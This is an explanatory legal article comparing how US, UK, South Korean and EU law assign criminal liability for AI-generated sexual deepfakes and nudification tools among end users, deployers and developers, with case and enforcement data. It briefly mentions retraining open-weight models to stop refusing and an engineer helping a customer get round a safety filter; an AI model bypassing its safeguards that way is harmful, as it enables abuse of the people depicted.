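# Criminal Liability for AI Harm: End Users, Deployers or Developers

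## The AI value chain and the ways the law can punish harm

Criminal liability for AI harm concerns whom the state may punish when an artificial intelligence system contributes to harming someone. The candidates are people and companies, not the system itself. In *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for the Council of Europe's committee on crime, Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) point out that a chatbot cannot morally judge its own conduct or be imprisoned. The developer trains an AI model or substantially modifies it. The deployer offers an AI system to others or runs one in its own business. The end user gives the system instructions or uses its output. Legislators have held different parties liable for different harms. They also choose between criminal liability, which punishes a party, and civil liability, which makes it pay the victim.

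### What each party sees and controls

Suppose a man uploads a holiday photograph of a colleague to an image-editing app and tells it to remove her clothes. The app belongs to a small company that pays a larger one for access to an image model over the internet, rather than training its own.

The developer of that model made its main decisions months earlier. It chose the training images, which influenced whether the model could draw naked bodies. It may have trained the model to refuse requests like this one, and it may also filter the model's inputs and outputs. Because the model runs on the developer's servers, its staff could in principle inspect the request, but the request arrives as one of millions through the app company's account, usually without the man's name. If the developer had released an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, it would not see the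 request, and the app company could retrain the model to stop refusing.

The app company is closer to the man. It writes the system prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies every request, and decides which features to offer and how to advertise them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as working within nested instructions from developer and user. An app company adds another layer of instructions. It also holds account details, payment records and each customer's request history, so it can notice someone who has uploaded pictures of forty different women.

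Only the man knows who the woman is and that she never consented, and only he decides whether to share the picture around the office. A filter cannot tell from a photograph whether its subject consented. The end user therefore knows or controls most of the facts that make the request wrongful, while companies closer to the developer end of the value chain have the means to stop thousands of such requests at once. Most of the disagreement about who should be held responsible for AI misuse starts from this division.

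The labels for these parties vary. The EU's 2024 AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, uses three labels instead: creators, who make a model; operators, who make a model and also offer it to the public through their own interface; and integrators, who build another firm's model into their own service, as a bank might with a customer-service chatbot.

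| Party | EU AI Act | Just Security |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that only releases or licenses a model | Provider of the model | Creator |
| Developer that also runs its own chatbot or image app | Provider of model and system | Operator |
| App company selling another firm's model under its own brand | Usually provider of the system | Integrator |
| Private person typing a request at home | Neither provider nor deployer | User |

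The app company in the example is a deployer in the everyday sense but probably a provider under the EU regulation, and the man on his phone falls outside the regulation's two main categories. A company that trains a model and also runs the app has a developer's control over the model and sees its customers as a deployer does, so it will find it harder to plead ignorance than a company that does only one.

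### Act and state of mind

A crime ordinarily requires an act and a state of mind (mens rea). The *Model Penal Code*, a template the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states drew on, sets out both requirements. The act must be voluntary, and a failure to act counts only if the offence or some other law imposes a duty to act. Releasing an image model without a filter is an act, but ignoring complaints about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded looks more like an omission. A prosecutor would then need to find a law that required the developer to respond.

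For the state of mind the Code has a ladder:

- A person acts *purposely* when causing the result is their conscious object.
- A person acts *knowingly* when they are aware that the result is practically certain.
- A person acts *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- A person acts *negligently* when they should have been aware of such a risk and were not.

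Recklessness and negligence both require a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding or reasonable person. This requirement separates criminal negligence from the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim. Where a statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code sets recklessness as the minimum.

The man in the example acted purposely. An app company whose records show that most of its customers use the app to undress strangers has knowledge. Leaving the records unread gives it little protection, because the Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the contrary. A developer that released a model after its testers reported the problem may have been reckless. A developer that never tested was at most negligent, and relatively few serious offences punish negligence. An awkward result is that a company that tests its model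 and records the findings gives prosecutors better evidence than one that does not test.

Just Security illustrates how serious the disregard must be with *People v. Knoller*, a California case about a woman whose dog killed a neighbour after repeated warnings and some thirty incidents in which her two dogs had threatened people or animals or got out of control. On that reading, the equivalent for an AI developer would be receiving credible, repeated warnings that a model was facilitating specific, serious harm, then deciding not to adopt feasible and widely recognised safeguards. General awareness that people might misuse the model would not be enough. Ford's acquittal over the fuel tank of its Pinto suggests that juries also set a high threshold.

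Accidents raise a different difficulty, which Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez call the negligence dilemma. Anyone who puts an AI system among people can foresee that it will malfunction at some point, but not how. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez reject unpredictability as an excuse, comparing it to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out and then pleads that tigers are uncontrollable. They also reject blanket liability for everyone involved, as disproportionate to the benefits of AI. They suggest punishing only conduct that falls below the state of the art or lacks reasonable measures against the risk. This middle position is sensible, but it requires courts to determine the state of the art in a field that changes quickly. The dilemma hardly arises for deliberate misuse. The man used the app as a tool, and existing offences can often deal with people who use AI to commit familiar crimes.

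Strict liability requires no proof of the defendant's state of mind. The *Model Penal Code* limits it to minor violations and to other statutes whose drafters plainly intended it. Krook would go further, making users of AI agents strictly liable for commonly known risks and developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. The proportionality objection from Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez is strongest against strict liability for users, because conviction without fault gives a person a criminal record, while a company pays a fine much as it would to a regulator.

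### Helping with someone else's crime

In the image example, the man commits the offence and the two companies only help. Accomplice liability covers people who intentionally help or encourage another person's crime. According to Just Security, US federal law requires the helper to take some affirmative step to further the crime, with the purpose that it succeed. Knowing about the crime and being indifferent to it is generally not enough. English law also requires an intention to assist or encourage.

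Even slight help can be enough for accomplice liability. Krook cites a 1997 English appeal in which the court considered a man who hears that someone plans to kill his wife and answers "oh goody"; those words would suffice as encouragement. A developer whose model generated the entire picture has contributed much more, but it is an accomplice only if it meant to help. Accomplice cases against technology companies therefore depend on evidence of intent.

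Companies seldom announce a criminal purpose, so prosecutors infer one. Just Security compares the convictions at the classified-ads site Backpage with the abandoned prosecution of the courier FedEx, looking at how specific the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around the crime. On all three factors, an app that advertises undressing as its main feature is more exposed to liability than a general image editor that some customers abuse, even if the editor's owner knows about the abuse. Ordinary accomplice law therefore partly distinguishes purpose-built tools from general-purpose systems, even without a special offence.

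Civil liability is not always easier to establish. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, a copyright case in which record companies had sued an internet provider over its customers' piracy. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that liability for customers' infringement now requires intent, which a plaintiff can show only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices of infringement, but it won on this point because it had not encouraged piracy and internet access has substantial lawful uses, according to the summary in Justia's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The ruling concerns copyright and does not change the law on other civil claims, such as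 negligence.

### How a company commits a crime

A company has no mind either, so the law attributes to it the state of mind of the people who work for it. The US rule goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). In 1904 the railroad's traffic managers had agreed to refund part of the published freight rate on sugar sent to a Detroit dealer, to stop the dealer from shipping by water. For most of the period, the refund was five cents of the 23-cent rate per hundred pounds. Federal law required one public rate for all. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the company $108,000.

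The railroad objected that the fine fell on innocent shareholders. The justices upheld the fine, attributing to the company the acts and intent of agents who had authority to set rates. Their reasons were largely practical, since the rebates had profited the companies and the authorities could not enforce the law effectively if only individuals faced punishment. The modern rule attributes to a company any crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

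The United Kingdom has taken a narrower route. Under its older test, prosecutors had to identify the company's "directing mind and will", which they could do easily for a small firm but rarely for a large one with dispersed decisions. A 2023 statute relaxed the test for economic crimes, and the relaxation has applied to every offence since 29 June 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026). Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an organisation commits an offence when a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in running them. The manager need not have had permission to commit the crime. According to the law firm Travers Smith's summary of the government's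 explanatory notes, it is enough that the act was of a type the manager could normally undertake.

The two rules would make an AI company liable for different employees' crimes. If a junior engineer knowingly helps a customer get round the safety filter to keep the account, the US rule could make the company guilty, whereas section 250 would not apply unless a senior manager had also committed the offence. If the head of a major product line does the same for private gain, a British company could be liable, while an American one could argue that it got no benefit. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that a British company can be liable even for an offence of which it was the victim.

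Good behaviour elsewhere in the firm is not a defence either. Hargreaves (2026) stresses in *Section 250* that a company stays exposed however good its compliance framework is. By contrast, under Britain's separate offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud, a company escapes conviction if it proves that it had adequate or reasonable procedures. That defence is attractive for anyone who wants AI companies to spend money on safeguards, because it gives them a definite legal reward for doing so.

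Section 250 can apply to foreign companies. But if all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom, the organisation is guilty only if it would have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. A decision taken entirely in California can therefore make a company liable only if the underlying offence also covers conduct abroad.

Managers can still be liable when their company is convicted, and some offences apply to them directly. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) describes a provision of the same Act under which technology executives risk prison if they fail, without reasonable excuse, to remove intimate images after an order from Ofcom, the communications regulator.

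Both the American and British rules still require a human to have committed the offence. In a large AI firm, one team may have the test results and another the customer complaints, so that no single person knows enough to be guilty. According to Just Security, prosecutors will probably argue eventually that an AI agent's acts count as an employee's. *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) introduces a proposal by the legal scholar Thomas Weigend that would allow such attribution only where people acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the machine.

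### Punishment and damages

In a criminal case, the state usually brings the charge and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Any fine goes to the treasury, and the victim may get nothing. In a civil case, the victim sues, needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and keeps any damages. Victims can sue without official approval, but they have to find the defendant and pay a lawyer. Prosecutors can obtain warrants to identify the person behind an anonymous account, but they may decline a case because they lack staff or interest.

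Insurance further separates civil from criminal liability. Liability policies commonly pay damages for carelessness, which secures money for victims and gives insurers a reason to ask about safeguards before setting a premium. Insurers generally cannot cover deliberate crimes, and many legal systems forbid them to pay criminal fines. A conviction also carries a stigma that a settlement does not, and can lead to a company losing public contracts and licences or end an executive's career. Gless and Whalen-Bridge would rely mainly on strict licensing and on compensation that requires no proof of individual negligence, and would not punish people merely for developing and selling self-learning robots. Their argument concerns accidents and applies much less to the man with the photograph, or to a company that courts customers like him.

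Four terms from the economics of law help compare these options. The *expected penalty* is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a £50,000 fine comes to £500. The *cheapest cost avoider* is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A *judgment-proof* defendant is too poor, well hidden or far away to be made to pay damages. A *gatekeeper* is an intermediary, such as an app store or a payment firm, that can block wrongdoing by refusing its services.

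Three criteria apply to every choice of whom to hold liable. *Enforceability* is whether the authorities or the victim can identify the defendant, reach them and prove the case, including the defendant's state of mind. *Chilling effects* are the lawful activities that people give up for fear of liability, such as releasing an open-weight model or building a medical image tool that has to handle nudity. *Upstream safety investment* is the money and effort that the rule leads developers and deployers to put into safeguards. A rule can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, strict liability for developers would relieve prosecutors of proving the developer's state of mind and give companies a strong reason to build filters, but it might also lead a small laboratory to release nothing.

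## Punishing people who make sexual deepfakes

Many legislators who have dealt with sexual deepfakes started with the end user. If the man who used an app to undress a colleague in a holiday photograph keeps the picture on his phone and shows it to nobody, he has not violated the main federal statute in the United States. In England he has committed an offence that carries up to six months in prison, and in South Korea one that carries up to seven years.

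### Publishing, making and looking

The American offence comes from the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which applies to anyone who knowingly publishes a "digital forgery" online. A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the subject is an adult, prosecutors must also prove four things:

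- She did not consent to publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant either intended harm or caused it.

A man who posts a sexual deepfake as a joke can be guilty if it damages the woman's reputation or mental health, even if he meant no harm. If the deepfake depicts a child, prosecutors must instead prove that he intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a deepfake is a separate offence.

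Sharing intimate deepfakes was already a crime in England and Wales, and creating one is now a crime too, even if nobody else sees it. Under section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a person commits an offence by intentionally creating what looks like a photograph or film of another adult in an intimate state, if that adult does not consent and the creator does not reasonably believe that they do. In deciding whether such a belief was reasonable, the court considers any steps the creator took to find out. Prosecutors need not prove a motive, but proving a reasonable excuse is a defence. Ministers waited months to bring the section into force. They did so on 6 February 2026, after what Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) describes as the controversy over sexualised images from the AI tool Grok.

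The same section makes it a crime to ask someone else for such an image, even if nobody makes it and wherever in the world the other person is. Korean court records suggest that this is a common way to obtain one. Baek and Park's 2025 report on deepfake sex crime for Gyeonggi Province, *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, summarises Jo Hye-min's study of 152 first-instance judgments. About 23% of the offenders had commissioned the image over social media or Telegram, compared with 14% who had used a phone app.

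A user whose prompt is refused by an app may not have committed either of the two English offences. No image exists, the request offence covers requests made to persons, and English law does not generally punish attempts at crimes that only magistrates can try. A prosecutor could argue that the user made the request to the company behind the app, but the wording of the offence does not settle whether that counts.

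South Korea has gone furthest in punishing people for sexual deepfakes. Its 2020 offence covered sexual composites made against the subject's will, but only if the maker intended to distribute them. Baek and Park report that Han Min-kyung examined the cases of 129 defendants and found that guilt often depended on this intent, which courts interpreted strictly. The legislature voted to remove the requirement in September 2024, and the change took effect that October. The same amendment made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view such material, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials... Punishment Even for Possession*.

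| | US federal law | England and Wales | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Publishing online or threatening to | Creating or requesting (sharing is a separate offence) | Making, distributing, possessing, buying, storing or viewing |
| State of mind | Knowing publication; for adults, also intended or actual harm | Intentional act without a reasonable belief in consent | Intentional act; no purpose of distributing needed since 2024 |
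| Maximum prison term | 2 years; 3 if the subject is a minor | 6 months | 7 years for making or distributing; 3 for possessing or viewing |

The Korean penalties are higher for people who distribute sexual deepfakes for profit: at least three years in prison. Some American states go beyond the federal statute. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a comparison of national laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly, lists Texas and Florida among the places that punish production itself.

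The definitions matter as much as the list of forbidden acts. Han found that most of the Korean images were crude composites rather than sophisticated deepfakes. Many of them would probably fail the American test, which requires an image to look authentic, even though a crude picture can also humiliate its subject. Baek and Park point out a gap in the Korean law, which does not clearly cover a picture that an AI model generates without an original photograph or recording of the victim.

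A ban on publishing is the easiest of these rules to enforce because publication often leaves public evidence. Evidence of private creation or viewing is usually on the offender's devices or in a company's records, and police tend to find it only when another complaint leads them to search the offender's phone.

### The first American cases

Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* reports that police learned of James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, when one of his adult victims complained of threatening messages. He admitted sending them, and data from his phone then revealed more victims. He could not rely on anonymity, because the women he was harassing knew him.

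From December 2024 to June 2025, a Columbus man harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. He made a video that appeared to show one of the women having sex with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He demanded nude photographs from victims' mothers and threatened to circulate images of their daughters if they refused. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos. Prosecutors counted more than 700 images he had made and posted to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. Investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone as nudity, abuse material or violence.

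Federal agents arrested Strahler in June 2025. On 7 April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. Prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the 2025 Act. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years, as 404 Media reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

That sentence is a poor guide to how severely the Act can punish. Publishing a forgery of an adult carries at most two years per count, and the Act excludes material covered by the federal laws on child abuse images, which have far higher maximums. The Act also took effect on 19 May 2025, near the end of Strahler's campaign. Most of the 15 years must therefore come from the other two crimes, both of which federal prosecutors could have charged before the Act existed.

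Two arrests in May 2026 test the Act more directly, because publication is the only charge. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleges in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* that Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey posted at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, which attracted millions of views. Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas allegedly posted about 113 albums of some 50 women, including women who were not public figures. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted. Hernandez's albums allegedly began with ordinary pictures that changed into sexual ones. His lawyers might argue that a viewer who watches the change can tell that the result is fake. The statute's test is how a depiction looks "as a whole", so a court may have to decide whether that means the final image or the entire sequence.

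In June 2026, US agents seized the domains CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which people had used to publish hundreds of thousands of sexual forgeries of famous women. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police reported the site to the Americans, who gathered evidence and passed it to France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cross-border cybercrime investigations. French police then opened their own case, arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. To take the domains, prosecutors only had to show a judge probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. A seizure can therefore stop publication before anyone has stood trial, although the operators can move the site to another address.

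### What the Korean figures measure

South Korea has the fullest enforcement data. Baek and Park bring together two series, one from the police and one from the regulator that asks websites to remove or block illegal content.

| Year | Deepfake sex offences recorded by police | Removal or blocking requests by the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 259 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 170 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 168 | 7,187 |
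| 2024 | 550 | 23,107 |

Between 2021 and 2023, recorded offences fell by about a third, while the regulator's requests nearly quadrupled. The requests are an imperfect measure because they depend on how hard the regulator looks, and one video can appear at many web addresses. Even so, offending probably did not fall in those years. It is more likely that victims did not go to the police, who many of them thought would achieve nothing.

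The 2024 surge in reports also began after journalists and victims drew attention, in August, to Telegram rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of women they knew. Police began a crackdown on 28 August, and reports rose from 1.85 a day to an average of 12.66 over the next four weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. Offending can hardly have increased sevenfold in a month. The Korea Times (2024) put the daily figure at 17.57 in the second week of September and 2.86 in late October. Deterrence may explain part of that fall, but so may a shrinking backlog of older cases and less news coverage.

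Baek and Park put the number of police reports at 964 for 2024, up from 180 in 2023. The Korea Times had already reported the same 964 by 25 October, so the full-year total was probably higher.

Arrests also rose. Seol reported in *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* that police arrested 963 people in the seven months after the crackdown began, up from 267 between January and its start. They formally detained 59 of the 963. A second, overlapping operation recorded 1,553 deepfake cases from November 2024 to October 2025. The Korea Herald reports that the police attributed the increase in cybersex arrests partly to better AI tools and partly to the wider law. The wider law makes comparison with earlier years harder, because a person who only watched a deepfake now counts as an offender.

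The latest figures cover all online sex crimes, not only deepfakes. Police uncovered 1,446 cases between mid-November 2025 and June 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026). That is roughly a third fewer per month than in the preceding operation. The drop may be an early sign that offending has fallen, but less intensive policing would also lower the count.

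Most of the older cases did not end in prison. Of 87 defendants whom the courts dealt with between June 2020 and June 2024, 24 received prison terms, 34 suspended sentences and 14 fines, according to Baek and Park's report. Jo found a higher share of prison terms, 43%, in her sample, but suspended sentences were still more common. An interviewee in NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) said that many judges consider the damage less severe than in a physical assault. These judgments mostly concern conduct under the old law, so they do not show how courts will use the higher maximum.

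### Why investigations stall

In 2023 the Korean police suspended 38.2% of their investigations into deepfakes, compared with 10.9% for digital sex crimes as a whole. According to Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, police dealt with 144 deepfake cases that year, sending 71 to prosecutors and suspending 55. They suspended 52 of those 55 because they could not identify or find the suspect.

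Police often need a foreign company to identify the person behind an account. South Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to overseas messaging services and platforms and received answers to 58%, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). An official at the content regulator said overseas sites rarely comply with removal requests. When they don't, the regulator asks Korean internet providers to block the page, but the original stays online and people can copy it elsewhere. South Korea has still not joined the Budapest Convention, although the Council of Europe invited it to in 2023. The French arrest shows what membership can achieve, but that site had published pictures of royalty and heads of state, and it is less certain that police would make the same effort for a schoolgirl in Seoul.

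The supply of deepfake tools makes more work for police. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Michigan Public that a convincing fake can cost a dollar or less. She also said that investigators can rarely tell which service an offender used without the offender's device or browsing history. Operators of these services buy several domains so that they can keep running if they lose one. Police who pursue users one by one therefore face many offences that cost little to commit, and each case may require them to seize a phone and get information from abroad.

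Kim reports that some child victims give up on making a complaint when they learn that their parents will find out. Korean investigation rules require police, in principle, to notify a minor's legal representative about the progress of the case. This problem would be easier to solve than foreign non-cooperation, since it needs only a change to domestic rules.

### When the offender is a child

Teenagers made up 61.8% of the deepfake suspects in the Korean operation that ended in October 2025. *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025) describes a 15-year-old who ran deepfake pornography channels on Telegram. Of the 506 people police had arrested by October 2024, 78 were under 14, the age at which criminal liability begins in South Korea. Raising the maximum sentence from five years to seven made no difference to those 78, and older teenagers usually go through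 a juvenile system that puts rehabilitation before punishment.

Schools often punish students sooner than courts do. In July 2026 police referred a high-school student to prosecutors for making and distributing deepfakes of three classmates, but did not detain him. The school violence committee reportedly ordered him to change schools, which separated him from the victims long before a court was likely to reach a verdict.

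Officials disagree with some researchers about what these teenagers understand. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum in August 2026 that many young suspects treated the images as entertainment and did not realise they were committing a serious offence. Suspects have a reason to claim ignorance, however. Baek and Park cite a 2024 Education Ministry survey to argue that young people already know that such acts are crimes and how much victims suffer. If they are right, warning pupils about the law will have limited effect. They would spend less of each lesson defining the offence and more teaching bystanders to support victims and stop passing images on.

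The American cases look similar. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who usually has five or six deepfake cases at a time, told Michigan Public that in most of them both the offenders and the victims were between 14 and 16. He wants schools to call the police as soon as they learn of an image, as they would for any other child abuse material.

### Removal within 48 hours

The United States and the United Kingdom have required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report, because convicting the person who posted an image does not take it off the internet. The requirement applies whether or not the police find that person.

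The American duty to remove these images took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after the criminal ban, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains. It applies mainly to public websites and apps built around users' own content, and also to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. The victim, or someone acting for her, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication. The platform must then remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened a website for complaints. It enforces the duty under civil law, so a platform that ignores a request does not commit a crime under this part of the Act.

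Platforms also have an incentive to remove too much. The Act shields them from claims over a good-faith removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting. The British version leaves more room for judgement, because a company may keep the content up if it considers the image is not an illegal intimate image or the report did not come from the subject or her representative.

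The British duty has applied since 29 June 2026 under section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It covers search engines as well as platforms and extends to copies that are "substantially the same", so cropping a picture should not be enough to keep it online. Ministers can also create a register of known intimate images and require companies to block them, with penalties of up to £3 million, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The government has warned that companies that fail to remove reported images could be fined up to 10% of global revenue or blocked in the UK, as MLex reported in *UK to require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours* (2026).

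Missing the deadline does not in itself make executives criminally liable. Ofcom must first issue a confirmation decision, which formally finds that the company has broken its duties and specifies what it must do about intimate images. If the company then fails to comply without a reasonable excuse, it commits an offence. Under section 202 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, an officer is also guilty if they consented to or connived in the failure, or if it resulted from their neglect. Neglect is a low threshold for an offence that can lead to prison, but prosecutors can use it only after the company has disobeyed a specific order.

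This procedure removes two usual obstacles to prosecuting companies. Ofcom's decision creates the duty to act that prosecutors would otherwise have to find elsewhere, and it makes it difficult for senior staff to claim they did not know about the problem. But the threat of prison applies only to images that somebody has already published and reported. An app that generates a picture and shows it only to the person who asked for it usually falls outside both removal duties, because it does not host the picture for anyone else.

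## Banning tools built to make sexual images

Convicting one user of a nudification app, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, leaves the app available to everyone else. In 2026 the United Kingdom and the European Union both targeted the suppliers. Making or supplying such a tool has been a crime in England and Wales since 29 June. Since 2 December, European regulators have been able to fine companies that put one on the market. Both laws cover the most blatant apps, but the other suppliers they cover are quite different.

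### What section 99 forbids

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images, or to supply or offer one for that use. Police do not need to find a customer, because offering is enough. The images are the realistic fakes of adults that English law already forbids people to create without consent. A "thing" can be a program, a data file or a service, so the offence applies both to downloadable software and to a website that uses its own servers to undress people in photographs. It also covers tools that only help to make the images.

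The ministers who proposed the offence explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that it targets the people and companies who design and supply these tools, not those who use them. They also said it covers every generator of intimate images, even one that customers use only with consent.

The hardest issue is deciding what a tool is for. The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for generating intimate images. The supplier's own account does not settle this. Terms of service that forbid nudity will not help an operator much if it promises nudity in the app's name, adverts and sample pictures.

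The government regards this as a strict liability offence, according to the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill European Convention on Human Rights Sixth Supplementary Memorandum* (2026). Prosecutors must prove that the defendant made or supplied the tool and that it meets the reasonable-person test. They need not prove what the defendant knew or intended, which is the main obstacle in accomplice cases against technology companies. Much of the remaining evidence should be easy to collect, because these services have to advertise what they do to attract customers.

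A defendant can still escape conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make intimate images without consent. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice argue that the burden should fall on the defendant because the supplier knows what precautions it took, and the offence would be much harder to prosecute if prosecutors had to prove the absence of precautions. A company that lets adult performers generate nude pictures of themselves, for example, falls within the offence and would have to rely on this defence, perhaps by checking each uploaded face against a verified customer. Asking users to tick a box to confirm consent would probably not be enough. Section 99 does not list the steps that count, so a cautious company cannot be certain that it has done enough until a court decides.

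Three narrower defences protect people who investigate crime, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom.

An internet company does not commit the offence if it only carries or temporarily caches a user's data. A company that stores a generator for a user does not commit it either, provided it did not know what the file was when it received it and promptly removed it or disabled access on finding out. A site where people share AI models can therefore host thousands of models without checking them, but it risks prosecution if it leaves a nudification model online after a complaint that identifies it.

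The maximum sentence is three years in prison, an unlimited fine or both, compared with six months for a person who creates a single image. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months is also subject to the notification rules for sex offenders. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is guilty too. Neglect alone does not make them guilty, although it does under the *Online Safety Act 2023* when a company disobeys an Ofcom order on intimate images.

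The offence applies to British nationals and British companies acting abroad, but not to foreign nationals or companies acting there. To convict a foreign operator, prosecutors would have to show that it supplied or offered the tool in England and Wales. Serving English customers over the internet may well qualify, but section 99 has no express provision on this. Even if it does qualify, someone would still have to bring the operator to court.

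### Generators of child abuse images

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a more serious offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, for tools that generate sexual abuse images of children. Ministers had not brought it into force by late July 2026, a month after section 99 took effect.

This offence covers possession as well as making, adapting, supplying and offering. The test is whether someone made or adapted the tool to create abuse images. There is no reasonable-person test and no defence of having taken reasonable steps. People who possess or supply a tool have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A person who received one unasked has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

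The ban on possession makes end users liable too. Once the section is in force, police who find such a model on a man's laptop can charge him even if he has deleted every picture he made with it. Before the Act, it was a crime to make, possess or distribute the pictures, but not the model. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who take an off-the-shelf model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of one particular child, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet reports this as a 26,385% increase, which implies 13 the year before.

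The same factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A court would apply the section rather than the factsheet, but the section's wording leads to much the same result, because a company that builds a general-purpose model has not made it for creating abuse images, even if an offender later adapts it for that purpose.

### The European ban

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act. The Record reported that EU governments had proposed such a ban after the sexualised images from Grok. The first prohibition bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that creates or alters realistic pictures, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific,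 informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second covers child sexual abuse material.

On those words alone, the ban would catch almost any capable image model. A further paragraph therefore limits it. A provider breaks the rule only if one of these conditions holds:

- Generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

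The second condition makes weak safeguards unlawful even in a product with many innocent uses. The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, give examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abusive accounts and acting on complaints. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, may also have to track misuse.

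It is less clear how good the safeguards must be. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while a recital accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital is more realistic because no filter catches everything, but a strict regulator could rely on the article. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had final guidance. The Commission's earlier guidelines on prohibited practices are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the AI Act means.

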